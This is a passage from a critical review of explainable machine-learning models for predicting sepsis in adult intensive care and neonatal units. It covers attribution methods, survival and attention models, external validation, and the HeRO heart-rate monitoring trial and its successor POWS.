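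Lauritsen and colleagues call deep Taylor decomposition a sound theoretical framework, but Sixt and Landgraf (2022) dispute this in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. The approximation is valid only if the root point lies in the region around the input where the network behaves like a single linear function. They tested 1,000 random inputs on a small network, and every rule they tried, including z-plus and w-squared, placed some root points outside that region. They also prove that a user who lets the root points vary with the input, as z-plus does, could justify any explanation. Shapley values, by contrast, are the only values that satisfy a stated set of conditions.

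The dispute is not settled. A 2022 study by Arras and colleagues concluded that explanations of this kind do not suffer from the problem. Sixt and Landgraf reran the study and took it mainly as evidence that the quality of an explanation is hard to measure. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that randomised networks often give nearly identical explanations, and proposes that the explanations show the information a network used, not how much each input mattered. On that reading, doctors should not treat the size of a dot in xAI-EWS as a measure of importance.

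Conservation does not resolve these objections, because it guarantees only that the relevance adds up to the output, not that it is divided correctly among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that some rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. Under z-plus, this could happen if a measurement raised the score through one neuron and lowered it equally through another, because the rule would count only the first path.

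### Inspection by doctors and later use

Emergency physicians judged the quality of the explanations by looking at them. Lauritsen and colleagues report no ratings from the physicians and no comparison with another method, though they suggest a rating scale for a future study. The physicians' approval would be weak evidence, because a display that highlights breathing and pulse will look reasonable to a doctor even if the network relied on something else. Doctors had also chosen the variables, and the developers repeatedly discussed the results with them to make sure that the models learned at least some accepted correlations.

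The accuracy results also come from a single cohort, with no temporal or external validation. Lauritsen and colleagues consider their data highly representative of Denmark and write that testing the model on a different population would be interesting and, with only 33 variables, feasible. Other groups cannot easily run that test. They can apply for the data, but according to the preprint, the code depends on proprietary libraries and cannot be released. Three of the eight authors disclose that they work for Enversion, a company in Aarhus.

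Later publications about xAI-EWS report no external validation or clinical use. Research Outreach's *xAI-EWS* (2020), a promotional feature that the team approved, suggests that the system could help doctors predict which COVID-19 patients will need ventilation, but describes only results on old records. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, a 2021 scoping review, calls such explanation methods promising but notes that hospitals have made little use of them. The group's 2021 study used different models and excluded admissions shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days. A working system could not exclude these patients because the length of a stay is unknown at admission. The group states that it did not intend to use those models on current patients.

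## Other explainable designs for adult patients

EASP and xAI-EWS are too large for a person to follow, so a separate method has to explain each prediction afterwards. Other groups use part of the model's own calculation as the explanation, or keep the whole model small enough to follow. Published scores are a poor guide to which design is better. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists eight models that predict sepsis four hours ahead on MIMIC-III under Sepsis-3, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.98. Chen and colleagues warn that the models' developers selected patients and applied the Sepsis-3 criteria differently.

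### Survival models that list the leading contributors

A typical classifier treats all hours within the prediction horizon alike, whether onset is one hour away or five. A survival model instead uses the time to onset to estimate the hazard, the rate at which sepsis begins among patients who do not yet have it. It treats a patient who reaches the end of the horizon without sepsis as having a time to onset longer than the horizon.

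Nemati, Holder and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Accurate Prediction of Sepsis*, built the Artificial Intelligence Sepsis Expert (AISE) on a modified Weibull-Cox model, which is a survival regression. In the standard form of that model, the hazard at time t is

H(t) = (ν/λ) × (t/λ)^(ν−1) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The part before "exp" is a baseline hazard that all patients share, with a shape ν and a scale λ fitted to the data. The rest raises or lowers it according to the patient's measurements x, weighted by β. If heart rate adds 0.9 to the sum, lactate adds 0.8, and platelet count subtracts 0.2, the total is 1.5 and the patient's hazard is e^1.5, or about 4.5 times the baseline. A baseline 2% chance of sepsis in the next four hours would then become about 9%. Sorting the terms by size shows which measurements contribute most.

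Every hour, AISE takes 65 features from the patient's record and bedside monitors. Nemati and colleagues developed it on about 27,000 intensive-care patients at two Emory University hospitals in Atlanta and tested it on about 42,000 in MIMIC-III. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for predictions 4 to 12 hours ahead, and performance was indistinguishable between the Emory and MIMIC-III patients. *Bug Wars*, a 2025 review of artificial intelligence in sepsis care, reports a specificity between 0.63 and 0.67, which means that about a third of the negative cases triggered a false alarm.

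Its successor, *DeepAISE* (Shashikumar, Josef and colleagues, 2019), passes the patient's hourly history through a recurrent neural network before the survival model. The network condenses the history into 100 numbers, which replace the raw measurements in the exponent. A measurement's effect can then depend on its context. For example, a high white cell count is common just after surgery, so the model can give it less weight than it would three days later.

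The sum in the exponent can no longer be read directly, so DeepAISE needs a feature attribution. For each input, the program calculates how fast the risk score rises as the input rises (the gradient) and multiplies that by the input's value. If the score rises by 0.04 for each unit of scaled heart rate and the patient's value is 2, the relevance of heart rate is 0.08. A gradient only describes small changes, so an extremely fast heart rate can get a low relevance if the score has already levelled off. The nurses' screen shows each patient as a card, with the risk on the front and the top contributors on the back.

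Shashikumar and colleagues also tested these lists, which Lauritsen and colleagues did not do for xAI-EWS. For every hourly prediction, they masked the ten features with the highest relevance in that hour. The AUROC fell significantly further than when they masked the ten most important features overall. Masking ten random features left it at about 0.90. So the hourly lists include features that the network uses. The result suggests that an overall ranking, like the one for EASP, is a poor guide to why a particular alarm sounded.

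On held-out Emory patients, DeepAISE had an AUROC of 0.90 four hours ahead and 0.88 twelve hours ahead. At a sensitivity of 85%, its specificity was 80%. Shashikumar and colleagues estimate that 1–2% of hourly windows in intensive care precede sepsis, which would mean 12 to 23 false alarms for every true one. They also ran a temporal validation, training the model on patients from 2014 to 2017 and testing it on later ones, and the AUROC was 0.88.

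They describe MIMIC-III, where the AUROC was 0.87, as an external cohort, but their methods section states that they trained and evaluated the model on each cohort separately. The result shows that the design works on Boston data after retraining, but not how well the Atlanta model would perform there without it. The abstract of the later journal version, which Physician's Weekly reprints, reports AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 at three health systems, but retraining at each one could also produce that range.

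Shashikumar and colleagues argue that DeepAISE does not simply reproduce the SOFA score, because a network that received only the change in the score had an AUROC of 0.54. This only partly answers the circularity argument, because DeepAISE also receives creatinine and other measurements used to compute the score, and these contain much more information than the change in the total.

### Attention weights

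An attention mechanism is a part of a neural network that computes a weight for each input and multiplies the input by it. Developers can then display the weights as an explanation. Rosnati and Fortuin (2019), in *MGP-AttTCN*, use this mechanism in three steps:

1. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing plausible curves through scattered points, estimates every variable at every hour. It learned two timescales, about two hours for noisy vital signs and about 64 hours for the steadier laboratory values.
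2. Two temporal convolutional networks compute the weights. Each hour gets a weight α, and each variable within that hour gets a weight β. There is one set of weights for "sepsis" and another for "no sepsis".
3. The score for each answer is the sum of α × β × y over all hours and variables, where y is the value in standard deviations from the average. A softmax converts the two scores into probabilities.

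Suppose a patient's heart rate is two standard deviations above average, and α × β is 0.15 for sepsis and 0.05 for no sepsis. The heart rate adds 0.30 to the sepsis score and 0.10 to the "no sepsis" score, a net difference of 0.20 in favour of sepsis. All the weights are positive or zero, so a below-average value cannot raise either score. Low blood pressure therefore raises the predicted risk only if it lowers the "no sepsis" score more than the sepsis score, and a doctor who saw only the sepsis weights could misread its effect. The two networks that choose the weights are not easy to follow, unlike the multiplication.

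Rosnati and Fortuin showed one patient's chart to a clinician, who found the weights plausible. A fast heart rate pointed towards sepsis, and a short prothrombin time (a measure of how quickly blood clots) pointed away from it. But the Gaussian process had inferred the short prothrombin time from the other variables, so the chart presented an unmeasured value as evidence against sepsis. A display for doctors would at least need to mark inferred values.

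Rosnati and Fortuin trained and tested their attention model only on MIMIC-III. Five hours before sepsis onset, its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.64 for a similar network without the attention weights and 0.49 for their reconstruction of InSight, a commercial model. Its AUPRC was 0.48, compared with 0.36 for the InSight reconstruction. Since the reconstruction ranked patients no better than chance, random guessing would probably have given an AUPRC of about a third, and the attention model was only modestly above that.

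These low scores are partly due to a demanding test. Rosnati and Fortuin used absolute onset matching and a broader sepsis label. An earlier study by Moor and others calculated a SOFA score only when all its components were available, which gave 1,797 septic patients. Rosnati and Fortuin counted unmeasured components as normal and found 7,936. They argue that sepsis in the added patients is harder to predict and more useful to find, since doctors who have not ordered the tests may not suspect it.

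This rule can also create false onsets. If a patient arrives with a failing liver, the SOFA score jumps when the first bilirubin result comes in, even though the patient's condition hasn't changed. The median onset was 3.4 hours after admission to intensive care, about when many first results would arrive, so some of these onsets may only mark the start of testing.

### Models that people can read directly

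Additive models, like the one Hagmann and colleagues used to test for circularity, add up one curve per variable, so they are more flexible than logistic regression and still readable. A doctor can see, for example, that the risk stays flat until lactate reaches 2 and then climbs. *Accuracy is not enough* (Yagin, Aygun and colleagues, 2025) applies an explainable boosting machine, which builds each curve from small decision trees, to emergency patients. Other developers reduce the number of inputs. *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* (Cantaş Türkiş and Varol, 2026) starts from 13 variables recorded on arrival. Its validation is internal, because the models are tested on 30% of the same 1,572 patients. The LIP score, an example cited in *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Healthcare*, needs only the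 lymphocyte count, a clotting measure and procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection).

Lemaire, Mellouli and Jaquet (2026), in *Temporal Sepsis Modeling*, compared a readable model directly with less readable ones. Their program summarises each patient's hourly measurements in features such as a maximum or a mean, and divides each feature into intervals only where the division improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. A naive Bayes classifier then combines the features:

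log odds of sepsis = log prior odds + Σ wⱼ × log [ P(xⱼ | sepsis) / P(xⱼ | no sepsis) ]

If a heart rate in a certain interval occurs in 30% of septic patients and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3. This finding triples the odds of sepsis if its weight w is 1, and multiplies them by about 1.7 if w is 0.5. The weights reduce double counting when features overlap.

With 98 features, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.985 for XGBoost and 0.945 for a recurrent network. All three figures are from cross-validation on 3,940 MIMIC-III patients, about half of them septic. The researchers kept only septic patients with six hourly measurements before onset and six after it. They filled gaps with the nearest value in the patient's record, so a measurement from after onset may have filled a gap before it. The comparison is still fair in that all the models had the same data, but a task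 on which XGBoost scores 0.985 is probably too easy to show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

The performance lost by using a simpler model is clearer on harder tasks. Chen and Hernández (2021), in *Towards an Explainable Model for Sepsis Detection Based on Sensitivity Analysis*, built 24 models from the public PhysioNet Challenge records and explained them by measuring how the output responds to changes in the inputs. Their best model used 142 features and had a utility of 0.427, while the best model with 20 features had 0.386. The 0.041 gap is wider than the gap between first and fifth place in the challenge. Shashikumar and colleagues found that DeepAISE beat both logistic regression and a plain Weibull-Cox model at every horizon. In Rosnati and Fortuin's tests, logistic regression competed well on the older, easier labels but fell behind on the new ones.

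Readable models therefore seem to lose some accuracy compared with less readable ones, though often only a little, and the loss depends on how hard the task is. None of these comparisons tested both kinds of model at a new hospital, where the simpler model's accuracy might drop less. However, the organisers' basic survival regression beat every leading entry on hospital system C.

### SEPRES at Ruijin Hospital

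Chen and colleagues built their Sepsis Prediction System (SEPRES) for the intensive-care unit of Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, which had usable records for only 453 patients, 144 of them septic. They first trained boosted trees and a six-layer neural network on 6,891 MIMIC-III patients and then adapted both to the Ruijin records, an approach known as transfer learning. For the network, they held the first three layers fixed while training the last three on the Ruijin data, and then adjusted all six. For the trees, they continued training the MIMIC-III model on the Ruijin data.

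Four hours before onset, the trees had an AUROC of 0.98 on MIMIC-III and the network had 0.96. At Ruijin, both scored 0.86 without adaptation. Models trained only on Ruijin patients reached 0.92, and the transferred ones reached 0.93, so almost all of the improvement came from using local data. Chen and colleagues conclude that transfer learning helps, but a difference of 0.01 on a test set drawn from 453 patients could easily be due to chance. The network's accuracy was lower after transfer (0.78) than with local training alone (0.84). A hospital in this position may benefit more from a few hundred of its own records than from thousands from Boston.

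SEPRES then ran live on 67 consecutive patients between February and June 2021. The AUROC was 0.86 to 0.90 at horizons of one to five hours, with specificities of 76–82%. For continuous monitoring, Chen and colleagues raised the alarm threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, and they report these outcomes:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 17 |
| No alarm | 6 | 29 |

The four numbers add up to 74, not 67, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the numbers are correct, the sensitivity was 79% and the specificity was 63%. The specificity was lower than in the first analysis despite the higher threshold, perhaps because continuous monitoring gives each patient many more chances of a false alarm. With only 28 septic cases, the true sensitivity could be from about 60% to 90%.

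Shapley values for SEPRES rank age, antibiotics, fluid balance and mechanical ventilation among the most important inputs. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of good interpretability and as a reason to study antibiotic use more closely, citing research in which the wrong antibiotics hastened death in mice. A simpler explanation for the high rank of antibiotics is that they are part of the Sepsis-3 label. Chen and colleagues accept that treatment inputs make the predictions depend on doctors' behaviour, but keep them because sicker patients get more treatment. The Shapley values are useful here mainly as a warning that SEPRES's predictions partly reflect the staff's own suspicion of sepsis.

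### Recent models with external tests

*Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports the most informative recent external test of an explainable model, although its models detect sepsis on arrival or admission rather than predict it hours ahead. The models use age, sex and routine blood results, including C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and the variation in size among monocytes, a type of white blood cell. The researchers trained the models on emergency patients in Palermo and also derived a set of diagnostic rules that a doctor can read. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 on held-out Palermo patients and 0.75 to 0.95 on five other groups.

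One of those five groups came from the intensive-care unit of the same Palermo hospital, so four are strictly external. The four are unusually varied, though. Two were in intensive care and two in emergency departments, some had Sepsis-2 labels and others Sepsis-3, and the Milan hospital's analyser did not measure monocyte size. The models can also leave a patient unclassified when the prediction is uncertain. This improves their scores on the remaining patients, but gives doctors no help with the uncertain cases, where it would be most valuable.

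Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BOBM*, report much higher external scores for a deep-learning model explained with Shapley values. Its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.95 on MIMIC-IV and 0.978 to 0.982 on two external datasets. Models normally score lower on external data, so a large improvement suggests that the external task was easier, for instance because the comparison patients were healthier. Li and colleagues also say that the model can monitor patients 7 to 28 days before doctors suspect sepsis, well beyond the four days at which the Charité group expected any model to fail. A high score at a week or more would more likely come from recognising chronically ill patients than from detecting the start of sepsis.

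The AUROCs in different rows of this table are not comparable, because the labels and horizons differ, but the two scores within a row show how far each model's accuracy held up:

| Model | Explanation | AUROC at training hospitals | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISE, Nemati and colleagues | Ranked contributors | 0.83–0.85 | About the same |
| DeepAISE, Shashikumar and colleagues | Gradient × input | 0.90 | 0.87, after retraining |
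| MGP-AttTCN, Rosnati and Fortuin | Attention weights | 0.66 | Not tested |
| Naive Bayes, Lemaire and colleagues | Readable model | 0.98 | Not tested |
| SEPRES trees, Chen and colleagues | Shapley values | 0.98 | 0.86, before local training |
| BOBM, Li and colleagues | Shapley values | 0.86–0.95 | 0.98 |

The SEPRES trees lost 0.12 when they moved from Boston to Shanghai, far more than the 0.002 that separated naive Bayes from XGBoost.

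### Explanation methods and missing biomarkers in 37 studies

Papapanagiotou, Karalis and colleagues surveyed this field in a 2026 systematic review in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*. They included 37 adult intensive care studies that used the Sepsis-3 definition and were published between 2019 and mid-2025. To explain predictions, researchers used Shapley values, LIME and models designed to be readable. LIME varies one patient's inputs slightly and fits a small linear model to the resulting changes in output. The reviewers did not count a ranking of important features as an explanation, because it cannot show why a particular patient got an alarm.

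The odds that a study used one of these methods rose by about 67% a year. At that rate, if 20% of studies used one in a given year, 29% would the next. Studies with explanations also scored higher for methodological quality, but this is weak evidence that their models were better, because the quality criteria appear to include explainability.

Heart rate, temperature and breathing rate dominated the explanations. C-reactive protein and procalcitonin, the two blood markers that doctors most often use for sepsis, were inputs in only a few models and rarely ranked among the top predictors. The reviewers attribute this to the databases, where both markers are often missing and infrequent tests can miss a peak. A marker's low rank or absence in these explanations therefore does not show that it has little medical value.

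Adding the two markers might not give earlier warnings. As the Italian blood-count study points out, doctors usually order them when they already suspect sepsis, so the orders would be another source of informative missingness. Routine blood counts avoid much of this problem because doctors order them for almost everyone.

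## Sepsis prediction in newborn intensive care

The best-tested sepsis score for newborns is a logistic regression on three measurements of the heartbeat. Nine American hospitals tested it in a randomised trial between 2004 and 2010. It is older and much simpler than EASP or xAI-EWS. Newer neonatal models resemble adult models more closely, but developers have had to build them from scratch because very little of an adult model applies to newborns.

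### Why adult models do not carry over

The infants at highest risk have a very low birth weight, under 1,500 grams. *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations* (2026) estimates that sepsis occurs in 11–32% of their stays in intensive care. Adult thresholds do not work for these infants. Their hearts beat about 160 times a minute, so nearly all of them would meet the adult SIRS criterion of a heart rate above 90. A mean blood pressure below 70 mm Hg adds a point to an adult's SOFA score but is normal in a preterm infant. Pauses in breathing and drops in blood oxygen are common in preterm infants even without infection.

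Hospitals also treat few such infants. One modelling study had usable data on 923 infants, with 162 episodes of sepsis, from about ten years at the University of Virginia's newborn unit. By comparison, the Boston records used for the Charité network contain more than 3,500 septic stays.

Neonatologists have no agreed definition equivalent to Sepsis-3. *Diagnosis of Neonatal Late-Onset Infection in Very Preterm Infant* (2021) describes current definitions of late-onset sepsis as varied and finds that clinical signs, blood markers and cultures are all of little value for early diagnosis. Model developers therefore write their own criteria for sepsis. *Identifying the critical parameters of late onset neonatal sepsis*, a modelling study on the newborns in MIMIC-III, compares variables across seven sets of these criteria.

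Most of these rules rely on a blood culture, which can miss real infections. Masino, Harris and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine learning models for early sepsis recognition* that staff can take only a little blood from a sick infant and that the blood may contain few bacteria. Doctors often continue antibiotics after a negative culture. In one of their two datasets, Masino and colleagues count an infant with a negative culture and six days of antibiotics as septic. The Virginia study requires a positive culture, so it would label the same hours as free of sepsis, and if the infant was infected, a correct alarm would count as false.

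The culture-based label avoids the circularity seen in the adult models. A culture result is not calculated from the infant's heart rate or platelet count, so a model cannot reproduce the label by learning a scoring table. The timing still depends on the staff, because onset is defined as the time the blood was drawn.

False alarms are a particular concern in newborns because they can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Antibiotics in infancy disrupt the developing gut bacteria, and researchers have linked this disruption to later immune and metabolic disease. Staff already investigate many infants who turn out to be uninfected. According to figures cited by Masino and colleagues, more than half of extremely preterm infants are evaluated for invasive infection at least once, and a third develop sepsis.

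### Early-onset and late-onset sepsis

Early-onset sepsis begins in the first 72 hours of life, usually with bacteria the infant acquired from the mother before or during birth. Late-onset sepsis begins after that, and in intensive care the infection often comes from the hospital, for instance through a catheter.

Early-onset and late-onset sepsis call for different models. An early-onset model typically makes one prediction from facts known at or soon after birth, such as gestational age, birth weight, maternal fever, and how long before delivery the waters broke. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal Sepsis Prediction* (2026), a narrative review, describes a Chinese study that compared six early-onset algorithms and explained them with Shapley values. All six had an AUROC above 0.90, and the best, a boosted-tree program called CatBoost, reached 0.975 with an AUPRC of 0.947. The reviewers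 point out that the study gave no confidence intervals for the AUROCs. The high AUPRC also suggests that septic infants made up a large share of the test set, probably far larger than in an ordinary unit.

*Predicting risk of early-onset sepsis in low-resource neonatal units* (2025) proposes a different kind of explanation, in which a nearest-neighbours model finds the past admissions most similar to the new one and reports what happened to them. For example, it might report that doctors diagnosed sepsis in 12 of the 20 closest matches and took cultures from 15. Doctors can understand this without knowing statistics. The program can also warn when even the closest matches are not very similar, which Shapley values cannot do. But past diagnoses record what doctors believed, and in a unit where few infants get a culture, the model would pass those beliefs on to the next doctor.

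Late-onset sepsis can begin on any day of a stay that lasts weeks, so models that predict it have to monitor the infant continuously.

### Heart rate characteristics and the HeRO score

Before a preterm infant looks ill, the heart rate often varies less from beat to beat and slows briefly at times, in what are called decelerations. *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis* notes that obstetricians know a similar pattern as a sign of fetal distress. The average heart rate is almost no help. Among infants in the randomised trial, it rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute in the hours near diagnosis. The cause of the pattern is unknown, but one idea is that the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, becomes more active because it also restrains inflammation.

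A program can't detect this pattern from variability alone, because each deceleration adds variability. These invented strings of eight heartbeat intervals show the problem:

| | Healthy infant | Infant near sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (milliseconds) | 370, 385, 360, 375, 390, 365, 380, 375 | 374, 375, 376, 375, 374, 376, 375, 405 |
| Standard deviation | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Squared deviations above the median | 350 | 902 |
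| Squared deviations below the median | 350 | 2 |
| Ratio | 1 | 451 |

The traces have nearly equal standard deviations, although the second is flat except for one slow beat. The ratio in the last row clearly distinguishes them. Sample asymmetry is based on this idea and compares deviations towards slower beats with deviations towards faster ones.

A further measure, sample entropy, describes how irregular the trace is:

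Sample entropy = −ln(A / B)

B is the number of pairs of short stretches that match within a set tolerance, and A is the number of those pairs that still match when each stretch is one beat longer. The entropy is 0.22 if 80 of 100 matching pairs still match at the next beat, and 1.20 if only 30 do. A healthy heart rate is harder to predict, so its entropy is higher.

The heart rate characteristics index, sold as the HeRO score, combines the standard deviation, sample asymmetry and sample entropy in a logistic regression. Its developers fitted the model at the University of Virginia and validated it externally at Wake Forest University before the trial. The regression gives the probability of sepsis in the next 24 hours, and the monitor divides this by the average probability, so a score of 4 means four times the average risk. The average in the trial was 0.62% a day, so proven sepsis would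 follow within a day of about 2.5% of readings of 4, or 1 in 40. Such a score is therefore a reason to check the infant rather than a diagnosis.

The monitor plots the score over five days, with half an hour of heart rate underneath. A doctor who sees the score rise can check the heart rate trace for flatness and dips. The screen doesn't show how much each of the three measures contributed to the score, but this matters less than it would for EASP, because the doctor can see the evidence in a single trace.

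### The randomised trial

*Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) tested whether showing the score to staff helps infants. The researchers randomised 3,003 infants of very low birth weight between April 2004 and May 2010, at an average age of 3.8 days. The computer recorded every infant's score but displayed it to staff for only half of the infants. The researchers told staff that if a score rose they should examine the infant at the bedside and consider blood tests, but the protocol did not require any action, and there were no alarms or thresholds.

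The analysis included 2,989 infants. In this table, P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the display had no effect, and a hazard ratio below 1 means a lower death rate with the display. The death counts for the heavier infants were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| Outcome | Score displayed (1,500 infants) | Score hidden (1,489 infants) | Comparison |
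|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator, out of 120 | 95.9 | 93.6 | P = 0.08 |
| Deaths | 122 (8.1%) | 152 (10.2%) | Hazard ratio 0.78 (0.61 to 0.99), P = 0.04 |
| Deaths, birth weight under 1,000 g | 100 of 756 (13.2%) | 133 of 757 (17.6%) | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) |
| Deaths, birth weight 1,000 g or more | 22 of 744 (3.0%) | 19 of 732 (2.6%) | Hazard ratio 1.11 (0.60 to 2.06) |
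| Deaths within 30 days of first proven sepsis | 36 of 358 (10%) | 61 of 379 (16%) | P = 0.01 |
| Blood cultures per month | 1.8 | 1.6 | P = 0.05 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 | P = 0.31 |

The trial found no significant difference in its primary outcome, days alive and off the ventilator. Its best-known result, one fewer death for every 48 infants monitored, was for one of four secondary outcomes. If four independent outcomes each have a 5% chance of appearing significant by luck, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will. By a simple calculation, two more deaths in the group with the display would also have raised P above 0.05.

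There are still good reasons to take the mortality result seriously. Infants in the two groups spent about the same time on ventilators (12.9 and 13.0 days), so the difference of 2.3 days in the primary outcome came almost entirely from survival. That difference was larger than the 2.0 days Moorman and colleagues had planned for, but it missed significance because the outcome varied more between infants than they had expected. Death is also hard to misjudge, even for staff who know which infants have the display, and no hospital had higher mortality in the display group.

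There were 30 fewer deaths with the display, and deaths within 30 days of a first proven sepsis accounted for 25 of that difference, as the theory predicts. The difference in these deaths remains when they are counted among all infants in each group (2.4% with the display and 4.1% without). This check matters because the display might change who is diagnosed with sepsis after randomisation, which could bias a comparison of only the infants who developed it.

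Moorman and colleagues did not study the mechanism, and they note that nobody can measure time to diagnosis when the true start of sepsis is unknowable. They suggest that the score may have led to earlier antibiotics for sepsis, and may also have drawn attention to other infections or to necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous inflammation of the bowel. Moorman's later essay, *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* (2022), states much more confidently that the mechanism was "as intended". It also lists a shorter length of stay among the benefits. The original report found no such effect, with 59.6 days in intensive care with the display and 58.7 without, so this claim rests on later analysis.

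Several later papers add detail about who benefited, but they re-examine the same infants and are not a second trial. *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*, by Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues, examined deaths from bloodstream infection. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* puts mortality after infection at 11.8% with the display and 19.6% without, and also cites better survival without neurodevelopmental impairment among infected infants.

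A second trial would be valuable partly because the first had ties to the monitor's manufacturer. The company supplied the equipment and the data software, and its staff entered corrections to older records when the hospitals or the trial office requested them in writing. Moorman and another author held shares in the company. An independent statistician did the analysis, and the paper states that the funders had no role in it.

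Reports from routine use are less encouraging. Masino and colleagues cite a large retrospective study in which the score failed to detect neonatal sepsis, and conclude that its predictive value in practice is uncertain. The study is apparently *Heart rate characteristic index monitoring for bloodstream infection in an NICU* (Coggins, Weitkamp and colleagues, 2015), which covers three years in one unit. This finding doesn't directly contradict the trial. A score can miss many infections at any fixed threshold and still help if staff examine infants more often when it rises, but the trial never tested waiting for the score before acting.

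*Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis* (2024) adds that gestational age strongly affects the score's predictive values, so the same score means something different in an infant born at 25 weeks than in one born at 32. *Meningitis, urinary tract, and bloodstream infections in very low birth weight infants* (2020) found that, among the trial's infants, the score rose in the day before doctors diagnosed bloodstream and urinary infections. It did not rise significantly before meningitis, where it was already higher at baseline.

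### Adding oxygen saturation

Infection also disturbs a preterm infant's breathing, which the heart rate reflects only indirectly. *Apnea, Intermittent Hypoxemia, and Bradycardia Events Predict Late-Onset Sepsis*, a multicentre study of infants born before 29 weeks, found that pauses in breathing and episodes of slow heart rate become more frequent before sepsis is diagnosed. Members of the group behind HeRO therefore built a successor, the Pulse Oximetry Warning System (POWS), which uses blood oxygen as well as heart rate (Kausch, Brandberg and colleagues, 2023, *Cardiorespiratory signature of neonatal sepsis*).

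They collected heart rate and oxygen saturation every two seconds from infants of very low birth weight at three hospitals: the University of Virginia (923 infants), Columbia University in New York (886) and Washington University in St. Louis (685). In all, 278 infants had late-onset sepsis, which meant a positive culture after the third day of life, at least five days of antibiotics, and none in the two days before. The model was built in these steps:

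1. A program cut each record into ten-minute windows and computed the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of each signal. Skewness shows whether the extreme values lie mostly on one side, as they do with decelerations, and kurtosis shows how far rare extremes dominate. The program also computed how closely the two signals moved together, since a pause in breathing can lower both.
2. The researchers labeled windows in the 24 hours before a positive culture as sepsis, dropped those in the following seven days, and labeled the rest as controls.
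3. They trained four kinds of model on the Virginia data only.
4. They averaged each model's output over four hours, took one value per hour, and tested it unchanged in New York and St. Louis.

The choice of algorithm made little difference to the AUROC. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.83 in Virginia, 0.79 in New York and 0.81 in St. Louis, and logistic regression had 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. Kausch and colleagues chose logistic regression because it is easier to explain. Their model uses seven features and fits curves instead of straight lines for some of them. They ranked the features by shuffling each one's values and measuring how far the AUROC fell. Skewness and standard deviation of the heart rate ranked highest across the models, so the newer model relies largely on the pattern that HeRO detects. This ranking describes the model as a whole and does not explain an individual infant's score.

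Kausch and colleagues then fitted regressions with different inputs to see what each signal added. The demographic inputs were birth weight, sex and age in days.

| Inputs | Virginia (training) | New York (test) | St. Louis (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.797 | 0.745 | 0.788 |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.706 | 0.703 | 0.683 |
| Both (POWS) | 0.820 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| Demographics | 0.781 | 0.800 | 0.836 |
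| Heart rate and demographics | 0.819 | 0.821 | 0.852 |
| POWS and demographics | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.853 |

Adding oxygen saturation to heart rate improved the model's performance by 0.046 in New York but by only 0.005 in St. Louis, which is within the margin of error. When the model also included demographics, oxygen saturation added only 0.009 in New York and 0.001 in St. Louis.

Three facts about the infant, two of them fixed at birth, ranked hours by sepsis risk better than POWS did in St. Louis and at least as well in New York. Hours since admission played a similar role in EASP. Late-onset sepsis came at a median age of 16 days and mostly in the smallest infants, while many control hours came from larger infants or from later weeks, so a model can separate the two groups without any sign of disease. Kausch and colleagues did not match control hours by age and birth weight, which would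 have removed this advantage, as onset matching does for adults.

POWS also tracks short-term changes in risk better than the demographic model. In the 24 hours before the culture, the average POWS risk rose from 2.5 to 4.8 times the baseline, while the demographic risk barely moved. When alarms counted as correct only if they were active in the 72 hours before sepsis, adding demographics to POWS lowered its sensitivity at a given number of alarms, even though it raised the AUROC. A nurse already knows that a 700-gram infant is at risk and needs to know whether something has changed since yesterday. The AUROC is the wrong measure for that purpose, and the rise before the culture is better evidence. But 4.8 times the baseline of 0.26% is still a risk of only about 1.2%.

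The external test was stricter than most in this field because it used a different hospital, a different patient population and, in St. Louis, a different brand of oximeter. However, it was not completely blind, because data from the test hospitals influenced the choice of inputs. Kausch and colleagues left out mean heart rate partly because its distribution differed among the three units and partly because including it worsened performance across them. About a fifth of the infants had no usable recordings, and in St. Louis the surviving recordings came disproportionately from smaller, sicker infants.

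POWS also scored higher than HeRO in Virginia (0.820 versus 0.795), but the comparison favours POWS because the researchers had fitted it to the same infants. The Virginia staff could also see the HeRO score throughout. If a high score prompted some of the cultures, it influenced the onset times used to judge both models.

POWS performed nearly as well using the pulse rate from the oximeter instead of the electrocardiogram, with AUROCs of 0.786 and 0.781 at the test hospitals. It would then need only one clip-on sensor, which could help hospitals with little equipment.

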